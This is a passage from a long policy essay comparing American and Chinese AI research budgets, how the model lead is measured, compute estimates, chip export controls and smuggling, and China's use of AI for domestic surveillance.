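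The central budget covers only about a ninth of China's research spending. Companies account for most of the rest, and China's State Council puts their share at more than 75%. But the state owns many of these companies. Those owned directly by the central government spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research in 2025 (Xinhua, 2026), more than a quarter of the national total. An analyst could reasonably classify that money as public or private, but counting it as public makes "Chinese government research" several times larger.

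MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, points out that the central spending targets leave out local budgets. It also finds China's public finances more strained than they appear and questions whether Beijing can afford such large increases for long. So the 10% rise is good evidence of Beijing's priorities in 2026 but weaker evidence of what it will spend in 2030.

### One sum, two exchange rates

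The claim that China has overtaken America in research spending depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. China spent 3,632.68 billion yuan on research in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). When the State Council announced the figure, it used a market exchange rate of about 7.11 yuan to the dollar, which puts the total at roughly $511 billion.

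The OECD converts at purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same basket of goods and services would cost the same in both countries. Wages and rents are lower in China, so a yuan buys more there than the market rate implies. The OECD's figures, which AAU reproduces, are $1.028 trillion for China and $1.009 trillion for the United States. Dividing the yuan total by China's dollar figure gives a rate of about 3.53 yuan to the dollar.

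| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | China, 2024 | United States, 2024 | China compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 7.11 | $511 billion | $1,009 billion | 49% behind |
| Purchasing power parity | 3.53 | $1,028 billion | $1,009 billion | 2% ahead |

For the same year and the same amount of yuan, China's science spending is either half of America's or slightly more than America's, depending on the rate used to convert yuan to dollars. China is slightly ahead at 3.53 yuan to the dollar, but the two countries would tie at 3.60, and statisticians fairly often revise these rates by more than that difference.

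Purchasing power parity is the better choice for most research, because salaries are the largest cost and Chinese laboratories pay them at local levels. It suits frontier AI less well, because the parity rate reflects prices across the whole economy, while training runs depend on advanced chips that sell on a world market. The parity rate is still roughly right for money spent on engineers, but money spent on Nvidia chips buys only what the market exchange rate implies, or less if export controls raise the price for Chinese buyers.

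The choice of conversion rate can reverse smaller comparisons too. China's counterpart to NSF has 41.86 billion yuan for its research fund in 2026, up 6.09%. CGTN (2026) converts this amount to $6.15 billion, well below the $8.75 billion that NSF received for the same year. At the OECD's rate for 2024, it would be nearly $12 billion, more than NSF received.

Basic research took 7.08% of China's total R&D spending in 2025, a record for the country, while the American share has been around 15% in recent years. China therefore spends about half as much as America on basic research even at purchasing power parity, and perhaps a quarter as much at market rates. The best evidence that advocates of a democratic lead have here is the rapid growth of China's spending, which rose ten per cent a year for five years. That rate doesn't depend on which conversion is used.

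### Why nobody knows China's AI budget

None of these figures isolates spending on AI. Neither government has a single budget line for it, because grants for computing, medicine, robotics and defence all fund AI research. The White House publishes an annual estimate that adds up the AI share of each agency's work, but China's published budget has no equivalent. According to a CSIS guide to the Chinese budget, Beijing gives no detailed national breakdown by category, and the central figures cover only a few headings, including science and technology.

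Military spending on AI is even harder to compare, because China doesn't publish how much of its defence budget goes to AI research. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, up 7%. China Daily says the United States spends far more, at over $900 billion.

Chinese government guidance funds combine some public money with money that officials try to attract from banks, state firms and private investors. When officials announce a fund, they give its target size. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 1,741 such funds by early 2020, with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, and found that the funds had raised less than half of it. Some of the money raised may also not have been invested yet. China's $138 billion national venture fund, for example, aims to attract that sum over 20 years. If it met its target, it would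 average about $7 billion a year, shared among AI, quantum computing, hydrogen and other fields.

In 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI in China had been $12 billion the previous year and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Others repeated figures of this size as though they described government research. In December 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated government research spending from published budgets and the share of grants that went to AI. Their provisional estimate for 2018 was a few billion dollars, with wide margins of error, roughly what the US government was then planning to spend. The figures of tens of billions that others had repeated were about ten times too high.

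Newer estimates tend to measure something other than research. In June 2025, analysts at Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with the government providing up to 400 billion, or about $56 billion. That forecast counts data centres and equipment, whereas CSET counted research, so both could be right. Quoting the bank's number as "China's AI research budget" would repeat the mistake of 2018.

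### Two American promises

In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI set a target for the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The commission's *Accelerating AI Innovation* explains that this would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Doubling each year to reach the target meant spending $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025.

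The government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the commission's plan called for $16 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) give the same result, excluding Defense Department spending. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested about $2.2 billion, or 7% of the commission's $32 billion target. Congress gave most science agencies far more than the White House requested, so actual spending was probably higher, though still far below the target.

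AI spending more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, although some of that rise may come from a broader definition of what counts. About half of the 2025 total is the AI portion of projects that agencies file under other headings, such as large-scale data analysis at the National Institutes of Health.

The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025, as AIP reported at the time. The official tables show about $850 million. These tables presumably leave out classified work and much of what the armed forces spend on putting AI into weapons, so American military AI spending is not very transparent either, and the real shortfall is hard to judge.

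The commissioners warned that a country relying too heavily on the private sector "will not win this strategic competition". The government then fell about 80% short of their target in 2025, and American companies still had the strongest models in 2026. This counts against the warning, at least over five years. A defender of the commission could answer that basic research takes decades to yield results, and that the companies were relying on ideas and graduates that public money had produced much earlier. That is plausible, but it also means the $32 billion was never likely to determine who led in 2026.

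Congress itself made the second promise in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which passed largely because of arguments about China. The Act authorised about $81 billion for NSF over five years, or roughly $16 billion a year, but Congress had to appropriate the money separately. Joel Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, writes that Congress appropriated almost none of the $81 billion. He must mean the increase, because NSF went on receiving about $9 billion a year. That comes to around $45 billion over five years, some $36 billion less than the Act authorised.

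The authorisation included $20 billion for a new NSF directorate meant to turn research into technology. Buntz (2025) reported in *NSF turns 75 with its doors closed* that lawmakers had still not followed through. The semiconductor industry did better because Congress wrote its subsidies into the act itself.

Widder, who has spent his career arguing for NSF's budget, finds that Congress has authorised doubling it four times in twenty years but has never funded a doubling. After inflation, the $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 is almost exactly what NSF received in 2006. Fear of China has led Congress to pass authorisations and finance chip factories, but it has done almost nothing to raise NSF's purchasing power.

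In July 2025 the European Commission proposed 175 billion euros for the EU's next research framework programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034. The current seven-year programme, Horizon Europe, started with 95.5 billion. The proposal would raise average annual funding from under 14 billion euros to 25 billion, before adjusting for inflation, but it covers all of science. It is still under negotiation and needs the agreement of member states and the European Parliament, so for now it is evidence only of what the Commission wants.

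### Public money beside private money

Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to CSIS, about 33 times what the federal government spent on non-defence AI research the following year. The sums have grown since, and four technology giants planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, or roughly NSF's annual budget every five days.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, since most of the companies' money buys data centres, and much of that capacity serves paying customers. Still, it explains why science budgets are such weak evidence of who leads in frontier models. A government could double or halve its AI grants without much effect on which laboratory releases the next leading model.

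Chris Borges and Yutong Deng argue in their CSIS piece that public and private research complement each other. Government agencies paid for the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s, and later much of the early work on neural networks, long before companies could sell any of it. Borges and Deng add that companies spend too little on research whose benefits they can't keep for themselves, such as work on privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works inside.

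The history is sound, but it comes from a time when almost nobody else was funding the research, and companies now do a great deal of basic AI research themselves. The point about neglected subjects is stronger. Research on making AI safe helps every laboratory, including a company's rivals, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. Anyone who wants democracies to lead in order to make AI safer therefore has a particular reason to care about public budgets.

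### Cutting science while invoking the race

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $3.9 billion for NSF, less than half of its previous budget. Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. The administration then requested $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, which Widder says would lower the success rate of grant applications from 19% to 7%.

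Congress resisted again, though less firmly. House appropriators backed a 20% cut, to $7 billion, while the Senate's November 2026 draft contains a small increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). A temporary law keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December (Harvard, *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*, 2026). In the first week of December, the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final figure.

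Even after a budget is enacted, the administration has some discretion over spending. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reported in 2026 that NSF had cut hundreds of its science programmes by up to 30%, and that the biology directorate lost $200 million. Congress had told the agency not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. Unnamed sources suspected, though nobody has confirmed it on the record, that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion programme for independent research teams.

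The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* compares the promise of a "Golden Age of Science" with the budget requests and concludes that the requests show the administration's real intentions. The foundation campaigns for research funding, so its view is unsurprising. But the administration's own figures support a narrower version of the charge, which is more awkward for people who invoke the AI race because the proposed cuts included AI.

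Including defence, federal funding for AI research was about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. The request for 2026 was $2.8 billion, a third less. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that published both figures, describes the 2026 request as a "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven strategy" in support of the *AI Action Plan*. It also says that federal AI research should help America achieve "global dominance".

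The administration's simplest reply is that it protected AI better than other subjects. At NSF, the request would have cut research classified directly as AI by 25%, from $549 million to $412 million, but all computing and networking research by 57%. The requests also prioritised quantum computing, and the 2027 request prioritised the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science. These choices show a preference for AI, but they don't explain why a government in a race for dominance would propose spending less on AI research than the year before.

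The Council gives two more reasons for the reductions. Agencies are looking for savings, and they usually spend more than they request in popular areas such as computing, so comparing last year's spending with next year's request exaggerates any fall. The second reason is fair, but it can't explain why NSF's computing research would drop from $1.96 billion to $836 million. Competition with China led to a proposed increase in only one of the Council's twelve research areas. That was electronics, which includes chips, where DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted $270 million more.

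Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in a May 2025 speech that spending more on the wrong research is worse than spending less on the right research, and that bigger budgets had not brought proportionate discoveries. Many scientists would agree that the grant system wastes time and favours safe projects. But that alone does not justify halving NSF's budget, and the administration would need to show that the cuts fall mainly on the wasteful part. An across-the-board fall in the success rate for grant applications to 7% would more likely make reviewers even more cautious.

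A better defence of cutting basic science is that a university grant in 2027 hardly affects who leads in AI if private laboratories decide that, and if self-improving AI settles it within a few years. The Council comes close to this argument when it says that federal research "intentionally complements industry investments". Someone who believes it can support the cuts and still sincerely want to win. But they can't consistently present China's research spending as a grave threat, because most of that spending has even less to do with frontier AI than NSF's does.

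The cuts are much harder to defend for those who expect an ordinary long rivalry, in which trained people and basic discoveries matter for decades. The trends look poor for Washington. The OECD found that the American government's research budget fell by 7.9% in real terms in 2025, while China's central government was preparing to raise its own by 10%. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* argues that American disinvestment is a greater danger than China's rise, which would give an advocate who holds this view more reason to worry about the American budget requests of 2025 and 2026 than about China's budget.

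## How the lead is measured and defended

Budgets are a poor measure of who is ahead in AI, so people usually compare the models and estimate how many months behind China is. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months and that America had roughly seven times China's compute. Other estimates of the lead from the same year range from about six weeks to eleven months, mostly because people count different things.

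### How to count months

The usual way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model on the day it comes out, find the earlier American model with the same score, and count the months between the two release dates.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it scores about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March, so by this estimate Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

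On another popular index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and the model was very good at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it still trailed an American model that was seven months old.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar split with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

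1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A statistical fit then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the results, weighting five subjects equally. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek itself had published, it looked level with models about two months old.

The individual tests show where the other six months come from. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the same models got 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which is a good reason to prefer its figure, although it still had to decide which five subjects matter.

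Unreleased models also make the lead harder to measure. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. Kimi K3 scored well below it, so the backward count would be the same if Mythos had never existed. The alternative is to count forward to when a Chinese model will match the best American one. scaling01 used trend lines to predict that a Chinese model would match Mythos around 7 March 2027, 11 months after the partners got it and more than 12 after Anthropic's staff did, assuming the staff had the same version. Chinese companies may also hold back models that outsiders can't count.

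Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. People who think China has caught up often prefer Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). But that figure doesn't measure how many months behind Chinese models are, and small differences near the top of a test can be large in practice. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, DeepSeek's model got two and a half times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5.

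| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's own tests | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, using its own tests | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
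| Freedom Frequency (Dan Wang) | November 2026 | Leading laboratories in each country | 6 to 9 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Time until a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview | About 11 months |

Dan Wang's range is a fair summary of the backward-looking estimates that use broad sets of tests. Figures of two months or less probably come from a developer's own results or from an index that favours coding.

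### Counting chips

Analysts compare compute in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B300 as about 2.5.

China publishes no total for its AI computing capacity, so researchers have to look for the data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents,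 with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The percentage was soon out of date. On 27 November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Comparing the largest sites also doesn't show how the countries compare overall. Two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a company can link several sites.

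Chip production is a broader measure of the lead. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will make 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reaches nearly the same result for 2026. The full version, from Epoch AI, estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Because each Nvidia chip is far more powerful, these totals are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s, respectively. Even at the extremes of the error ranges, Huawei's compute is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

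Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, while America has only about seven times as much as China. The ratios differ because Huawei's output in one year excludes other Chinese chipmakers and all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought or smuggled. Any national total is partly a guess because Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many.

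A compute lead also doesn't produce a proportionate lead in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but argued that total compute mattered more. The prediction failed by Epoch's index. The argument about compute is still a good one, because compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run as well as how good the model is. Even so, with seven times China's compute, America led by less than a year in late 2026.

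### Adoption, exports and talent

Adoption at home is hard to measure, and surveys give conflicting results about which country is ahead. Dan Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. That optimism may make adoption easier in China, but it isn't a measure of how much people use AI.

Open-weight models make it even harder to say whose AI a country is using. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese models inside American companies, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.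 They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and wanted America to build better open models.

If DoorDash runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American data centre, that counts towards American adoption and compute, and also towards China's share of the world's models. It may earn the Chinese developer nothing. The chairs could reasonably worry about security and dependence, but a Chinese company that gives away its model doesn't get the revenue that pays for the next one. Anthropic said in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release for their best models, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly two months later.

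DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

A country can sell models, chips or whole data centres abroad. China is doing well with models, since anyone can download them, but less well with chips. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This fits quite well with Anthropic's warning, a pessimistic scenario in which Huawei can fill foreign data centres only because American chips meet demand in China.

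China probably does best on talent. In the same Stanford index, it accounts for 41% of the top AI papers. But American companies keep much of their most valuable work unpublished, so papers are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. Researchers' nationality is a poor guide too, because many of those in American laboratories come from China. Dan Wang says they move for the salaries, the colleagues and the access to compute. If he is right, a lead in chips helps a country attract researchers.

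### Export controls since 2022

The main defence of the lead is a set of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The first, in October 2022, limited the combination of how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated quickly but exchanged data slowly, and sold it to China legally. BIS changed the rules in 2023 to block such chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor at training models but good at running them.

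In its last weeks the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It had already banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It relented in July, but Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia told investors that it had sold no H20s in China that quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted.

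That December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators to discuss chip sales, according to Fortune (2025). The National (2025) reported that Huang wanted senators to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder, and that Trump was considering allowing sales of the much stronger H200. Trump later allowed them, with conditions. CFR calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could make until 2028 or 2029.

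Policy tightened again in November 2026 with a new rule that Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the first policy response to a scandal around Huang. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, during a board investigation that followed allegations of Chinese espionage.

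The rule covers rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute, far below Horinger's 81,000. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The rule also formally repealed most of the Biden system.

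Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the service, so in early December 2026 it was too soon to judge how well the rule worked.

Over these four years the US government banned a chip, lifted the ban, permitted a better chip, and then restricted rentals it had long allowed, which makes export controls hard to judge as a single policy.

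### Smuggling, renting and distillation

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chips leaking into China, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without asking where the chips ended up.

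Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about five times the power capacity of the Horinger buildings.

Renting chips was legal for most of this period because the law covered their sale, not their remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Amodei was fairly relaxed about renting in early 2025, telling ChinaTalk that America could cut off rented chips instantly, whereas a company that owns chips can "make model after model". But he still wanted Washington to end large-scale renting eventually, because customers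 keep the models they train.

Distillation requires only accounts with an American company, not imports of restricted chips. A laboratory can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and it can also have the stronger model grade its model's work. American companies look for suspicious accounts, and some hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that rivals can't copy it. Amodei compared the problem to cybersecurity, where defenders never finish. By May 2026 the White House had published a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill.

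Nobody has shown how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, and the blogger scaling01 considered distillation as a cause. The blogger also gave more ordinary explanations, that labs which are behind already know which methods work and that the index tests skills labs can easily train for.

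### Can America get a 12 to 24 month lead?

Anthropic says that closing these gaps may make it possible "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". The reasoning is that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and recursive self-improvement would add to that advantage. A follower without chips or a stronger model to copy falls further behind each year.

The paper does not calculate how those measures would produce a lead of those months, but a crude estimate is possible. Anthropic cites a study that expects tighter controls to give America about 11 times China's compute. Models have tended to improve by a similar amount with each doubling of compute, so the lead should grow with the logarithm of the ratio. If a sevenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of six to nine months, an elevenfold advantage would correspond to about seven and a half to eleven months. The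 two ratios may not measure the same things, and the estimate ignores distillation. But it suggests that stopping the chip leaks would not produce the whole lead, and that the rest would have to come from ending distillation or from AI that speeds up its own development.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, American companies release new models in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Measured this way, from an American release to a similar Chinese one, the lead may already be about 11 months. Twelve months is therefore a modest goal, but 24 is much more ambitious, because the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months. A 24-month lead would almost certainly require the compounding that Anthropic expects and much better enforcement than Washington had managed by 2026.

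### Do the controls help China catch up?

The main objection to blocking chip sales is that it pushes China to learn to do without America. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China is a sale for Huawei, which then has the money and customers to improve. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but should also offer China the most competitive chips they could, as crypto.news reported. Paul Triolo goes further in The Cairo Review, putting the cost to chip and equipment companies outside China at hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they could have spent on research. He also points to China's retaliation, including restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, and thinks DeepSeek and Huawei show how hard it is even to slow China down.

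DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is usually cited as proof that a Chinese company had come close to the American frontier, apparently for about $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei replied that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year anyway, and that R1 was roughly on that trend. Relying on a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek hadn't confirmed, he also said the company probably had around 50,000 chips. About 10,000 were H100s, which someone must have smuggled or bought through a front company. The rest included H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally before BIS restricted them, and H20s, which might have helped with R1's later training.

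R1 therefore gives both sides some support. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train on chips with slow connections, the kind of ingenuity that critics of the controls predict, though they largely used chips that Washington had allowed or failed to stop. Leaky controls didn't keep a talented company from the frontier, but that doesn't establish what tight controls would do.

The evidence since then is mixed too. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. According to Anthropic, American officials and journalists have said that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train its latest model as of May 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training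 for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented. That may be changing, because Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are starting to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim that needs checking.

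Scarcity has not made every Chinese model small or efficient. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model released as of July 2026, and scaling01 finds that it still reasons less efficiently than American models.

Chinese chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market by 2025, but that is weaker evidence for Huang than it appears, because a teardown of Huawei's best chip of that year found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through the end of 2028. Huawei does better on some narrower comparisons. If its newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters a lot for running trained models.

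If selling chips to China, as Huang proposes, slowed Huawei down, Beijing would have good reason to limit the purchases, as it has already done. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of American chips on China's AI "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. China could use the imported chips to build better models now and still develop its own chip industry.

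Amodei accepts part of Nvidia's argument. In 2025 he said China probably would catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this would be too late to matter because the critical period was 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. Dan Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to American ones, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with vertically stacked circuits, its main hope of making up for China's older factories, in 2030. The two sides therefore disagree less about chips than about how soon AI will change the balance of power. If Amodei is right about the dates, the controls will have had most of their effect before China can replace what it lost. If Jeffrey Ding is right that the change will be slow, the long-run harm he warns of could outweigh a few years' advantage.

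## What an authoritarian lead would change

How much the length of the lead matters depends on what China's government could do if it were ahead. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He warned that Chinese laboratories would run risks with uncontrolled AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Advocates usually add that AI would make dictatorship in China harder to escape, and that China would sell the same tools to other dictators.

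All of these are plausible. But China already uses AI for some of these purposes even though its best models are months behind, so a democratic lead alone can't prevent them.

### Repression with fewer police

Anthropic shares Amodei's view that AI could free rulers from depending on people to enforce their orders. Its main example is Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to Anthropic, security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". This example supports only part of the claim, because the technology helped the police decide whom to look for, but the camps and checkpoints still needed guards.

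There is better evidence on whether machines can replace police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports about China from 2014 to 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

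They started by asking whether security agencies buy more of this technology after unrest. For each prefecture *i* (the level of government below a province) and each quarter *t*, they estimated

AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + controls

The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country at once. β was about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), purchases rose by a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. A third factor might drive both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that local weather helped to predict on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. That raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the method involves random draws, and the median result across 100 of them was 0.24.

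It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how prefectures with more and less police AI reacted to weather that favours unrest:

unrest(i, t) = β₁ × AI(i, t−1) + β₂ × weather(i, t) + β₃ × weather(i, t) × AI(i, t−1) + controls

With an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations (β₂). A stock one standard deviation larger cut that effect by a quarter, to 0.69 (β₃ = −0.23). The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone had no such effect. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought had no such effect either, so the result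 is less likely to merely reflect richer or better-run local governments.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Anthropic's claim. It suggests that AI took over some of the surveillance, although the state still needed officers to make arrests.

The study is least informative about Xinjiang, the harshest case, because its main estimates leave out contracts with provincial governments, which signed almost 40% of the security contracts there. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

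All of this happened before ChatGPT existed. Chinese police needed good facial recognition, not the best general models, and China was already among the world's leaders in facial recognition. Frontier models could add a great deal because they can interpret what people write, but a government wouldn't need to lead in AI to get much of that benefit.

### Does repression at home threaten anyone abroad?

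In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Nathan J. Robinson objects that none of this gives Americans a reason to fear China. He calls being authoritarian "an internal characteristic of countries", and Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Robinson thinks the question should be whether a country is aggressive, meaning it poses threats beyond its borders.

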